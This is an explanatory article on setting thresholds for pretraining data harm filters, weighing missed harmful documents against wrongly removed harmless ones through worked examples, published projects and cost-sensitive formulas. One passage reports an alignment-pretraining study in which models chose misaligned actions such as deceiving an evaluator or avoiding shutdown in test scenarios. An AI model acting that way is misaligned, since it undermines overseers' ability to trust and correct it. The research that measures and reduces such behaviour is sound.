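# Estimating what each type of harm-scorer error costs when setting a pretraining filter's threshold

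## What a filter threshold decides, and what its errors cost

Pretraining data filtering removes certain documents from the text a language model first learns from, so that the finished model lacks some kind of knowledge or some habit. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict each next word in hundreds of billions of words of web pages, papers and books, and picks up facts about nearly everything the text covers, including weapons. The alternative to filtering is to try to remove such knowledge afterwards, but methods for doing so have a poor record. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) cites a series of studies in which a few steps of further training brought the knowledge back.

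Pretraining corpora are too large for any team to read by hand, so developers filter them with software. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used about 410 million documents for the main stage of pretraining alone. A harm scorer, which may be a trained classifier or a simple rule, scores each document by how harmful it is or how close it is to a hazardous topic. The developer chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores at or above it. Any threshold will let some harmful documents through and remove some harmless ones. The right threshold depends on how each kind of error affects the trained model.

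### From score to training set

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a small language model they had fine-tuned on labeled examples to score every document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest.

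O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, first screened documents by searching for 6,178 technical terms, which takes less compute than running a classifier. They kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining set, without further review. In the two-stage version of the filter, the rest went to ModernBERT, a text classifier that reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one). They split longer documents into chunks and removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold.

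A developer can also choose how much data to remove and let that determine the threshold. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject. They ranked documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones until 20% of the corpus's tokens were gone. The threshold is then the score of the last document removed. This number means little without its scorer. Chen and colleagues settled on 0.939 and O'Brien and colleagues on 0.0105, but readers can't tell from those numbers alone which filter was stricter.

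No threshold perfectly separates harmful documents from harmless ones, because their scores overlap. Scorers respond to subject and vocabulary, which harmless text can share with harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues found that the ModernBERT filter had removed a Wikipedia page on a college basketball tournament cut short by the COVID-19 pandemic, a news report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, and a programmer's question about protecting .NET software from reverse engineering. Harmful text can also look ordinary. A hazardous paragraph may sit inside a long, otherwise dull document, or appear in a lecture transcript when nearly all of the scorer's labeled examples were scientific papers. Some text is useful to both vaccine researchers and attackers, so careful people would disagree about its label.

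### Two errors at two thresholds

A miss is a harmful document that the filter leaves in the training data, and an over-removal is a harmless one that it takes out. According to Glarou and Jaggi, misses let the model learn the unwanted subject in the ordinary way, while over-removals discard text that might have been useful for something else.

In an invented example, a corpus has 1,000 documents, 40 of them harmful, and a developer tries the same scorer at a threshold of 0.8 and then at 0.5.

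| | Removed at 0.8 | Kept at 0.8 | Removed at 0.5 | Kept at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 harmful documents | 28 | 12 (misses) | 36 | 4 (misses) |
| 960 harmless documents | 12 (over-removals) | 948 | 60 (over-removals) | 900 |

Lowering the threshold cuts the misses from 12 to 4 and raises the over-removals from 12 to 60. With a given scorer, a lower threshold always trades fewer misses for more over-removals, because it can only remove more text. Reducing both errors at once requires a better scorer.

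### Error rate, error count and downstream cost

At the threshold of 0.8, the filter in the example makes 12 errors of each kind. It misses 12 of the 40 harmful documents, a miss rate of 30%, and wrongly removes 12 of the 960 harmless ones, a rate of 1.25%. Harmless text is usually so much more common that even a tiny error rate on it can produce most of the mistakes.

Error rates also depend on which documents a team tests. O'Brien and colleagues found that their list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous-topic documents in a test set, and that 44% of the documents it flagged were on the topic. Given the make-up of that set, those figures imply that the list flagged roughly 69% of the harmless documents in it. In the pretraining corpus, the list flagged only 8.42% of all documents. The test set was full of general biology papers and web pages that already contained the listed terms, which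 are the harmless documents most likely to be flagged. A developer who multiplied the 69% rate by the size of the corpus would greatly overestimate how many harmless documents the filter removes.

Errors also need to be counted in tokens, because a model trains on tokens. If the 12 misses are forum posts of 500 tokens each and the 12 over-removals are textbook chapters of 10,000 tokens each, the filter has wrongly kept 6,000 tokens and wrongly discarded 120,000.

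None of this gives the downstream cost, meaning the change in the trained model's measured behavior or capability that an error causes. Finding that requires training a model and testing it. Two tests recur in this work. WMDP, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), is a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions that stands in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity without asking for anything dangerous. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge across 57 subjects, and its biology questions help show whether a biological filter removed too much material close to its target. Both have four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy on WMDP fall from 33.7% to 30.8%, which cut the margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. WMDP is imperfect, though. O'Brien and colleagues found that always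 choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology part, and they built a subset that leaves out the questions other models could answer from the options alone.

A scorer that does well on a classification test may not lower the trained model's score on the hazardous questions. Chen and colleagues compared scorers on synthetic documents, and the most accurate was a large model given a written description of what counts as harmful. When they added it as a second step after their small fine-tuned scorer, the trained model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

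A scorer can be wrong often without harming the model much. O'Brien and colleagues concede that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, but when they removed every document that the list of terms flagged, the model's average over four general benchmarks fell only from 56.05% to 55.53%. The score on MMLU alone fell further, from 44.92% to 43.21%, and standard benchmarks may not test much of what the filter removed.

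Rare errors can also do a lot of damage. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was trained on English pages with occasional scraps of French, but its makers could still get basic French out of it. In their own experiment, they randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, though further increases mattered less once the rate was high. They worked with individual tokens rather than whole documents. Because they flipped labels in both directions, the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from misses and how much from over-removals.

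The mismatch arises mainly because documents differ in influence, meaning how much each one changes what the model can do. Developers train scorers to recognize text *about* a subject, but they want to remove text that makes the model *better* at it. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this gap and say that some highly influential text could pass a classifier unnoticed. They also cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who found that influence varied a good deal from token to token within a single document.

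Wrongly removing a long document discards more tokens, and it is also more likely to happen if the filter removes a document whenever a single chunk scores above the threshold. If each harmless chunk independently has a 1% chance of scoring too high, a harmless one-chunk web page has a 1% chance of being removed, and a harmless book of twenty chunks has a chance of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Repetition in the data can multiply a scorer's errors, but it can also make each error matter less. Exact copies of a document get the same score, so one misjudgment about a page with hundreds of copies becomes hundreds of errors. But a harmful document that the filter misses should add little to what the model learns if the remaining documents contain the same information, and could add a lot if it is the only account of some technique. Similarly, wrongly removing one of a thousand explanations of photosynthesis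 should hardly matter. This reasoning is based on how training works and doesn't establish how large the effect is.

### Only the documents near the threshold are in play

Moving the threshold in the invented corpus from 0.8 to 0.5 changes the filter's decision on 56 documents, 8 harmful and 48 harmless. These form the near-threshold band, the documents with scores close enough to the threshold that a modest change in it reverses the decision. The filter treats the other 944 documents the same at either setting. The developer therefore needs the marginal cost of each type of error, which is the downstream cost of making slightly more of that error than at the current threshold. The average cost over all harmful or all harmless documents can lead the developer to move the threshold in the wrong direction.

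Suppose each of the 28 harmful documents that score above 0.8 does 10 units of damage if it stays in the training data, and each of the other 12 does 1 unit, for an average of 7.3. Suppose also that losing a harmless document does 1 unit of damage. A developer who uses the average will lower the threshold, expecting to prevent 8 × 7.3 = 58.4 units of damage while causing 48. But the 8 additional harmful documents this removes do only 1 unit each, so lowering the threshold prevents just 8 units of damage while causing 48.

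Harmless documents in the band tend to be closer in subject to the filter's target than typical harmless documents are. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did most of its harm to chemistry and biology, so they compared their filters on those subjects. In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained, with about a billion parameters, removing the most medical fifth of the corpus raised the loss on medical questions by 1.27 (loss is higher when the model assigns the right answer a lower probability). It raised the loss on biology questions by 0.44 and on general questions by 0.03, so an estimate of the damage based on general questions would have missed nearly all of it.

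Borderline documents may often have little influence, as in the example with 10 units and 1, but a scorer that measures relatedness doesn't ensure this. The harm from each additional error also changes as the threshold moves. If the steep-then-flat pattern in the label-flipping experiment holds for misses, the first few harmful documents that get through a strict filter do more harm than the same number added to those a loose filter already lets through.

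### What takes the place of the removed text

Developers usually hold the amount of training fixed, so other data replaces the documents a filter removes. The effect of every filtering error therefore depends partly on the replacement data. When a filter removes a harmless document, the model loses what it would have learned from that document but gains what it learns from the replacement, so the error improves the model if the replacement is better.

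Teams replace the documents they filter out in different ways. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered set from a larger pool, so that it had as many examples as the unfiltered one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, resampled documents that had survived the filter, which left 453.5 billion unique tokens in a run of 500 billion. O'Brien and colleagues chose replacements more carefully during annealing, the last stage of base-model training, which uses a smaller and higher-quality data mix. They replaced what their two-stage filter removed with documents that contained the listed terms but that ModernBERT had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same. The resulting model averaged 57.88% on the general benchmarks, almost two points above the unfiltered one. Removing biology text is unlikely to have improved the model's general ability. The gain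 could come from the change in the data mix, or from chance, since they trained only one model for each setting.

The value of the replacement may also depend on the length of training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies quality filters, not harm filters, and reports that a billion-parameter model, given enough training steps, reached its best loss on the unfiltered pool of web text. Large models apparently tolerate a lot of low-quality text. If that carries over to harm filters, a discarded harmless document might help a model in a long training run more than another pass over the retained documents would.

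### What a model knows and what it tends to do

WMDP and MMLU measure what a model knows, but a filter may instead be meant to change what a model tends to do. In that case, other training text can outweigh the effect of documents the filter misses. Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters and gave them scenarios with a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving an evaluator or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Keeping all of that discussion and adding about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well reduced it to 9%. On a second group of questions, for which the team had written no synthetic documents, the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%.

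O'Brien and colleagues tried the nearest equivalent for knowledge, mixing deliberately false documents about biological threats into the annealing data, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. They speculate that precise knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, so removing those documents removes the knowledge, while tendencies such as toxicity can emerge without precise knowledge. They suggest this partly to explain why Maini and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on data filtered for harmful content were sometimes easier to attack, even after safety training. If they are right, the cost of a miss in a filter for toxic text could be close to zero, or even negative, at a threshold where a miss in a filter for weapons knowledge does real damage.

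## How published projects chose their thresholds

Most frontier AI developers filter their pretraining data as part of their safety work, according to Rathi and Radford. At least five research projects have published a threshold, or the share of data it removed, along with a reason for the choice. None of the five derived the threshold from separate estimates of how misses and over-removals affect the trained model. They used simpler rules, and several just judged that misses matter more.

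Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the best F1 score, a standard measure of classifier performance. Glarou and Jaggi fixed the share of the corpus to remove. O'Brien and colleagues chose a very low threshold because they preferred removing harmless documents to missing harmful ones. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, chose a cutoff on a six-level severity scale to catch as much harmful text as possible. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds before choosing one.

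| Project | Scorer | Threshold | Share removed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Token and document classifiers | Best F1 on held-out documents | 3% to 50% of tokens in a separate sweep | Fairest balance of precision and recall |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Linear classifier on text embeddings | Score at which the budget runs out | 20% of tokens | Remove nearly all medical documents |
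| O'Brien and colleagues, term list | Count of listed technical terms | 2 terms | 8.42% of pretraining and 9.36% of annealing documents | Keep misses low |
| O'Brien and colleagues, two-stage filter | ModernBERT, on documents the list flagged | 0.0105 | 4.96% of annealing documents | Keep misses low, with little tuning |
| O'Brien and colleagues, extra-weak filter | The same | 0.5 | 0.94% of pretraining and 2.02% of annealing documents | None given |
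| Minder and colleagues | SafeLM classifier, levels 0 to 5 | 3 | 4.7% of distinct documents, 5.5% of tokens | A wrongly flagged document only gains an added comment |
| Chen and colleagues | Small fine-tuned language model | 0.939 | Undisclosed | Less hazardous knowledge, no significant drop on harmless tests |

### Giving both errors the same weight

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, or one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful. In document counts, F1 equals 2H ÷ (2H + misses + over-removals), where H is the number of harmful documents removed, so misses and over-removals have equal weight.

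In the invented corpus of 1,000 documents, filtering at a threshold of 0.8 removed 28 harmful documents, with 12 misses and 12 over-removals, for an F1 of 56 ÷ 80, or 0.70. Filtering at 0.5 removed 36 harmful documents, with 4 misses and 60 over-removals, for an F1 of 72 ÷ 136, or 0.53. Choosing the threshold with the higher F1 therefore gives 0.8, and would do so even if each miss did a thousand times as much damage as each over-removal.

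This rule was sensible for Rathi and Radford, who wanted to compare removing whole documents with removing individual tokens and considered F1 the fairest way to balance precision and recall. They computed F1 on held-out documents from FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages they trained their models on. Precision depends on how much of the test set is harmful, so a different test set could have led them to a different threshold. A developer trying to keep weapons knowledge out of a model has less reason to weight the two errors equally.

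A single F1 score can also hide large differences between kinds of harm. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, HarmFormer, to sort web pages into safe, toxic and topical ones. Topical pages discuss a harmful subject neutrally, as a news report or a guide to suicide prevention might. HarmFormer's F1 score on toxic pages was 0.85 overall, but 0.91 for sexual content and only 0.51 for hate and violence. Most of its false alarms were pages that only reported a harmful incident. Toxic pages made up 2.1% to 4.1% of the web corpora that Mendu and colleagues analyzed, and topical pages made up 3.4% to 10.6%. A scorer that responds only to a page's subject could easily remove more harmless pages than harmful ones.

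Mendu and colleagues also tuned thresholds for two existing scorers, choosing 0.4 for Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of short texts, and 0.05 for HateBERT, a hate-speech classifier. Even at its tuned threshold, Perspective API caught only 51% of the toxic pages in a hand-labeled test set of 491, with a precision of 0.80.

### Removing more in order to miss less

Glarou and Jaggi rejected the F1 threshold for their filter because it would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training data. They set a removal budget of 20% of tokens instead, to get higher recall. This cut removed 99% of the medical test documents, but its precision was 0.45, so more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical. If medical documents are about as long as other documents, these figures imply that medical text was roughly 9% of the corpus, and the filter removed more than twice that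 amount.

The 99% figure relies on labels from a language model. Glarou and Jaggi had the model label 50,000 documents and checked it on 300 others that they labeled by hand, where its F1 score was 0.89. A medical document that the model failed to label as medical doesn't count as a miss, even if the filter left it in the training data.

Glarou and Jaggi base their belief that misses are harmful on other people's experiments. They cite Shilov and colleagues (2025), who found that a model quickly gets better at the unwanted subject when even a few documents about it pass the filter. They also cite Rathi and Radford, who found that a weak classifier can still filter effectively if the developer lowers the threshold and trains with enough compute, though the model's performance suffers in general. Glarou and Jaggi didn't systematically vary the quality of their own classifier. Their tests of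 the filtered models measure the combined effect of everything the 20% cut removed and left behind, so they can't show whether 15% or 25% would have been better.

In the same project, Glarou and Jaggi used the same scorer with a second, much higher threshold. Their main method adds occasional training steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text. For those steps they used only documents scoring at least 0.75, which held 5% of the corpus's tokens. Precision at that threshold was 0.94 and recall was 0.51. A harmless document wrongly included in this set does more damage than one wrongly filtered out, because the model trains against it as well as losing the chance to learn from it. They therefore accepted missing about half of the medical documents to keep harmless ones out. They had no numerical estimate of the damage from either type of error, but they chose each threshold based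 on what an error would do in that use.

O'Brien and colleagues also say that they leaned toward over-filtering to keep misses low. When making their list of technical terms, they kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in their labeled papers were in papers on the hazardous topics. They chose this threshold by trying several values on validation data.

For the second stage, they report that a ModernBERT score threshold of 0.0105 removed about 5% of the annealing documents, but they don't explain why 5% was the right amount. They may have lowered the threshold until the share looked suitable, which would explain the odd number and make it another removal budget, but they don't describe it that way. They acknowledge that more tuning might have improved the results and say they kept it to a minimum to avoid overfitting, which means making a choice that works well only on the data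 used to make it.

Comparison with the extra-weak filter, which used a threshold of 0.5, shows roughly how many documents this choice affected. The term list flagged 9.36% of the annealing documents, and ModernBERT removed a little over half of those at a threshold of 0.0105 and about a fifth at 0.5. The documents that scored between the two thresholds made up 2.94% of the annealing set, or about 2.6 million of its 89 million documents. If the scores were calibrated, so that 10% of the documents scoring 0.1 were on a hazardous topic, each of those 2.6 million was more likely to be harmless than harmful.

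O'Brien and colleagues trained and released a model for the 0.5 threshold but left it out of their benchmark comparison of filters, so their published results can't show how removing those 2.6 million documents helped or hurt the model. Testing even a few more thresholds would have taken a lot of compute, since each full training run took about five days on 128 high-end GPUs.

### What a recall of 98% covers

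A policy of accepting over-removals makes sense if the filter really does catch nearly all of the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues tested their term list on two sets of documents:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers and rewritten versions of them | 98.02% | 58.28% | 0.73 |
| The same, plus web documents labeled by a language model | 98.21% | 44.02% | 0.61 |

The papers came from the WMDP project, whose experts had separated the papers on hazardous topics from those on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite some of the papers as lectures, exams and articles, because web text is far more varied than scientific papers. The second test set also included 7,664 real web documents that Llama 3.3 70B, a larger language model, had labeled.

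Those web documents tested only one of the two errors, over-removal, because O'Brien and colleagues had collected Llama's labels for documents that the term list had already flagged. The list could hardly miss any hazardous documents in that set, and nearly every harmless one was bound to be an over-removal. The published figures support this, since they imply that the list flagged essentially all of the 7,664 documents. That explains why precision fell by 14 points while recall barely moved.

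The 98% recall therefore applies to papers similar to those from which the terms came, and to rewritten versions of such papers. The second test set could not include a forum post that explained a technique in everyday language without using any of the listed terms. The filter may catch most such posts or very few. O'Brien and colleagues conclude from these tests that they are probably filtering out the vast majority of hazardous documents. The tests support that conclusion better for scientific papers than for the rest of the web.

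Llama's labels are more informative about precision. Llama labeled about 75,000 flagged web documents and classified 8,538 of them, or 11%, as being on a hazardous topic. If those documents were typical of what the list flags in the pretraining corpus, and if Llama's labels were mostly correct, nearly nine in ten of the documents the list removed from that corpus were over-removals. Both precision figures in the table are much higher than 11% because both test sets contained a far higher proportion of hazardous papers than a web corpus does.

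The same labels help explain the effect of the 0.5 threshold. The list flagged 8.42% of the pretraining corpus, and 11% of that is just under 1% of the corpus, close to the 0.94% that the extra-weak filter removed. This match is expected, since ModernBERT had learned partly from Llama's labels, but it suggests that a threshold of 0.5 removes about as many documents as Llama would have judged hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed many more by choosing 0.0105.

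### A severity cut and the reason behind it

Minder and colleagues wanted to give a model the values of a well-behaved assistant from the start of pretraining. They had a language model write first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, that judged the content of selected documents against a written set of values, and they inserted these into the text. To select the documents, they used a classifier from the SafeLM project of Maini and colleagues, which rates text from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). They treated every document rated 3 or higher as harmful.

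Minder and colleagues used a six-level scale, which offered only a few possible thresholds. Their cut at 3 flagged 4.7% of the documents in the deduplicated corpus. A cut at 2 would have flagged 12.9%, and a cut at 4 would have flagged 2.0%. They would have needed a more finely graded score to choose a threshold between these.

They audited the classifier by having Claude Opus 4.6, a far larger model, relabel samples of the flagged documents. The first sample held 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe. Claude labeled only 2.7% of them severe and 61% benign (level 0 or 1). Typical false positives included domain-registration records, chemical safety data sheets, source code and search-engine spam.

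The 2.7% figure makes the cut look less accurate than it was. A document that belongs at level 3 or higher is correctly placed above the cut, even if the classifier exaggerated its severity. Claude put 39% of the sample at level 2 or higher, so the share that belonged above the cut is between 2.7% and 39%.

The documents that the classifier rated exactly 3 are more relevant to the threshold, because a cut at 4 would have left them unflagged. They make up more than half of all flagged documents. Of the ones Claude relabeled, 85% received a rating below the cut of 3. If Claude's labels are right, raising the cut to 4 would have removed more than five wrong flags for every harmful document it let through.

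Minder and colleagues also found that the classifier rarely underrated the documents it had flagged. Of 1,000 documents that the classifier had rated 3 or 4, Claude considered only three severe. But both samples came from above the cut, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the audit doesn't measure misses below it. They therefore chose their threshold to favor coverage without knowing how many harmful documents it missed. About 95% of the corpus lies below the cut, and if just one in 200 of those documents were harmful, the misses would outnumber the documents that the classifier had correctly rated 3.

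They kept the threshold where it was despite the low precision. They reasoned that a wrongly flagged document merely gets a reflection on harmless text, while a harmful document below the threshold goes untreated. This is a good argument for their main method. They even added reflections to an equal amount of randomly chosen benign text, so that the assistant's voice wouldn't appear only alongside harmful content.

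The argument doesn't apply to the filtered model that Minder and colleagues trained for comparison, even though it used the same cutoff. They kept the flagged documents in the training batches so that each model would see the same batches, but masked the loss on those documents. The filtered model therefore processed the text without learning to predict it. A wrongly flagged document lost all of its direct training value, and no other text replaced it. The flagged documents held 27.6 billion tokens, or 5.5% of the training data.

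The corpus repeats some high-quality documents two to seven times, which multiplied some of these mistakes. A mistake about one of these documents adds as many as seven harmless comments in the main method, and removes as many as seven copies of a good document from the filtered model's training data.

This affects how far Minder and colleagues' comparison applies to filtering in general. Their filtered model used a threshold that suited a different treatment, and the classifier mostly flagged harmless text. A filter with a higher threshold, or with replacement data, might have performed better. A higher threshold might also have made the model worse, if the few harmful documents rated 3 had a large influence on it. They didn't train filtered models at other thresholds, so their results don't show which would have happened.

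### Choosing after training

Chen and colleagues chose their threshold by training models on data filtered at different thresholds and comparing each one with a model trained on unfiltered data. For each threshold, they weighed the remaining accuracy on hazardous questions against performance on prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge. Filtering at 0.939 lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions with no significant drop on the harmless tests. They present this threshold as one reasonable choice among several and say that a developer could choose a different trade-off for a different use.

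This rule comes closest of the five projects' rules to using downstream costs, but it doesn't separate the costs of the two types of error, since every change in the threshold alters both.

Some of the apparent success of 0.939 could also be luck. Chen and colleagues report its results on the same tests they used to compare thresholds. When several thresholds perform about equally well, the one that scores best has usually benefited from noise. Their mathematics results were noisy enough that filtering seemed to help at some thresholds and hurt at others. Testing the chosen threshold on new questions, or with a second training run, would show how much of the advantage remained.

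Chen and colleagues don't disclose what share of the data they removed. Another team could have used that share as a starting point for its own search with a different scorer. Rathi and Radford defined the thresholds in their sweep by the share of tokens removed, from 3% to 50%, which makes those settings easier for others to reproduce.

Glarou and Jaggi also chose a threshold after training, but only for token filtering, which they were comparing with their own method. They wanted both methods to reduce the model's general ability equally, so that they would differ only in how well they suppressed medical knowledge. The F1 rule would have removed 9.2% of tokens, but at the smallest model size, 113 million parameters, they found that removing 15% gave about the same general loss as their own method. They kept 15% for models of up to 521 million parameters. For the billion-parameter model,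 they raised it to 20% and weakened their own method to keep general performance comparable across sizes. A threshold that balances two effects in a small model may need adjusting in a larger one, even with the same scorer and corpus.

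## Turning error costs into a threshold

A developer who can estimate what each type of error costs can calculate the threshold. The method comes from cost-sensitive classification, the branch of machine learning for decisions where one kind of mistake is worse than another. Its basic principle is to make the decision with the lowest expected cost for each example (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*). This can mean removing a document that is probably harmless.

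### From two costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a document is harmful, given its score. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of an over-removal, both in the same unit. Keeping the document has an expected cost of p × C_FN, because with probability p it is harmful and the filter has missed it. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Removal costs no more than keeping when

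(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Rearranging this gives the rule: remove the document when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss costs nine times as much as an over-removal, the threshold is 0.1. Ten documents that each have a 10% chance of being harmful will contain, on average, one harmful document and nine harmless ones. Keeping all ten results in one miss and removing all ten results in nine over-removals, so both choices cost the same.

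Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) use the same formula in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* and point out that only relative costs matter. Doubling both costs doesn't change the threshold, so the developer needs only their ratio.

### When a correct removal has a cost

The formula above assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Elkan gives a more general version with a cost for each of the four possible outcomes. If C_TP is the cost of removing a harmful document and C_TN is the cost of keeping a harmless one, the threshold becomes

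(C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP)

Correctly removing a harmful document can still have a cost, C_TP, because a model may learn something useful from harmful text. Rathi and Radford cite studies in which models trained on less toxic text were harder to align on toxic requests, though in their own medical experiment, removing individual tokens made refusal training work better. Suppose a miss costs 9 units, an over-removal 1 and a correct removal 3, while keeping a harmless document costs nothing. The threshold is then 1/7, or about 0.14, compared with 0.10 if correct removals cost nothing. If removing a harmful document costs at least as much as keeping it, the filter shouldn't remove anything.

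If the replacement data is good enough that an over-removal improves the model, the formula gives a threshold that removes the whole corpus. That threshold is wrong because the developer would run out of better text long before then. The costs in the formula can only be right for small changes to the training data.

Elkan also warns that all four costs need the same baseline. He criticizes the cost table in a dataset of German loan applicants, where refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0. A bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money either way, so the two entries should be equal. The profit it gives up by refusing a good customer is already counted as a benefit of lending to one.

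Developers can easily make the same mistake with filters. If a developer trains one model with some harmful documents and another with replacements, the difference between the models is an estimate of C_FN − C_TP, because it already includes anything useful the first model learned from the harmful documents. Subtracting a further cost for correct removals would count that useful part twice.

Costs can also vary from one example to the next. Elkan describes a bank that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 40%, and a $1,000 payment if the chance is at least 4%.

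Document length can have a similar effect. Suppose a hazardous chunk of text does 100 units of harm wherever it appears, and losing a harmless chunk does 1 unit. The threshold for a one-chunk web page is 1/101, or about 1%. For a twenty-chunk book with at most one hazardous chunk, removing the book does 20 units of harm if every chunk is harmless and 19 if one is hazardous, because the harmless chunks are lost too. The threshold is therefore 20/101, or about 20%. A filter that removes any document with a single chunk above a fixed threshold doesn't adjust for length.

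### Working backwards from a threshold to a cost ratio

A reader can also run the rule backwards to find the cost ratio that would justify a published threshold. If the threshold is t and correct decisions cost nothing, then

C_FN / C_FP = (1 − t) / t

*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) supports this use of the formula by showing that every classifier on the boundary of what is achievable is the best one for some fixed weighting of the outcomes. The developer may not have had that weighting in mind.

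O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold for their ModernBERT filter at 0.0105. If the filter's scores were calibrated, a score of 0.0105 would mean a 1.05% chance that the document is on a hazardous topic, and this threshold would imply that a miss is about 94 times as costly as an over-removal. A threshold of 0.5 would imply that the two errors are equally costly. But the scores are probably not calibrated, partly because of the data O'Brien and colleagues used to train the classifier.

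Of its 198,184 training documents, 67,517 (34%) were on a hazardous topic. A classifier learns how common each class is in its training data, so its scores will tend to be too high if hazardous documents are rarer in the corpus. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers often train on data in which a rare disease is overrepresented.

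Elkan proves a correction for this that uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The developer multiplies the classifier's odds that a document is harmful by the odds of a harmful document in the new population, then divides by the odds of a harmful document in the training set.

Suppose 1% of the documents that ModernBERT reviews are hazardous. The calculation for the 0.0105 threshold is:

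- odds at the threshold: 0.0105 / 0.9895 = 0.0106
- odds in the training set: 67,517 / 130,667 = 0.517
- odds among the reviewed documents: 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.0101
- corrected odds at the threshold: 0.0106 × 0.0101 / 0.517 = 0.00021

These odds are about 1 to 4,800, so the threshold would make sense if a miss were about 4,800 times as bad as an over-removal.

The 1% figure is an assumption and is probably too low. The share is 11.4% in Llama's labels for the flagged web documents, which gives a ratio of about 380.

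| ModernBERT threshold | Implied cost ratio, uncorrected | Corrected to 11.4% hazardous | Corrected to 1% hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 51 |
| 0.0105 | 94 | 380 | 4,800 |

Even the corrected ratios are doubtful. Elkan's correction assumes that the proportions of the two classes have changed but the kinds of documents within each class have not. But about 90% of the hazardous training documents were scientific papers or rewritten papers, while ModernBERT mostly reviews web pages. The web pages in its training set came from the sample that Llama labeled, so about the same share of them were hazardous as in that sample. If ModernBERT learned to distinguish web pages from papers, its scores for web pages may already reflect the right proportion. In that case, the uncorrected ratio of 94 could be more accurate than 380.

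The scores also apply to chunks, while the decision applies to whole documents. If each chunk of a twenty-chunk book had an independent 1.04% chance of being hazardous, the book would have a 19% chance of containing a hazardous chunk. The filter would still keep the book, but it would remove a one-chunk page with a 1.06% chance of being hazardous. This mismatch probably affects few documents, because the average document in the pretraining corpus is about 1,200 tokens long and a chunk can hold 8,192.

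Neural networks are often poorly calibrated even on data like their training data. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), most existing classifiers are uncalibrated, and many are overconfident, giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) reports that temperature scaling alone is a poor basis for correcting class proportions, and that adding a separate adjustment for each class works better.

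A developer who doesn't know how common harmful documents are in the new corpus can estimate this from the classifier's scores on it. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), such estimates got worse as calibration worsened, but they were still much better than no correction. If the classifier gives an example a probability of exactly zero, rescaling leaves it at zero.

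A more direct approach is to label a sample of documents at several scores, then set the threshold at the score where the share of harmful documents reaches the value from the cost formula. Elkan recommends this empirical method for a type of classifier that ranks examples well but gives extreme probabilities. When the value from the formula is very low, the method needs large samples. If a team labels 500 documents with similar scores and finds five harmful ones, the estimated share is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the implied cost ratio could be anywhere from about 40 to 300.

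### Why 0.939 has no cost ratio

Chen and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.939. If their scores were calibrated probabilities, this choice would imply that they considered an over-removal about 15 times as bad as a miss, which would be a strange judgment for a team trying to remove weapons information.

The strange result may come entirely from the proportion of harmful documents in the classifier's training data. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful but only one pretraining document in 1,000 is. After Elkan's correction, the threshold implies that a miss is about 65 times as costly as an over-removal. The same threshold can therefore imply that either error is the worse one, depending on the proportion of harmful documents in the training data.

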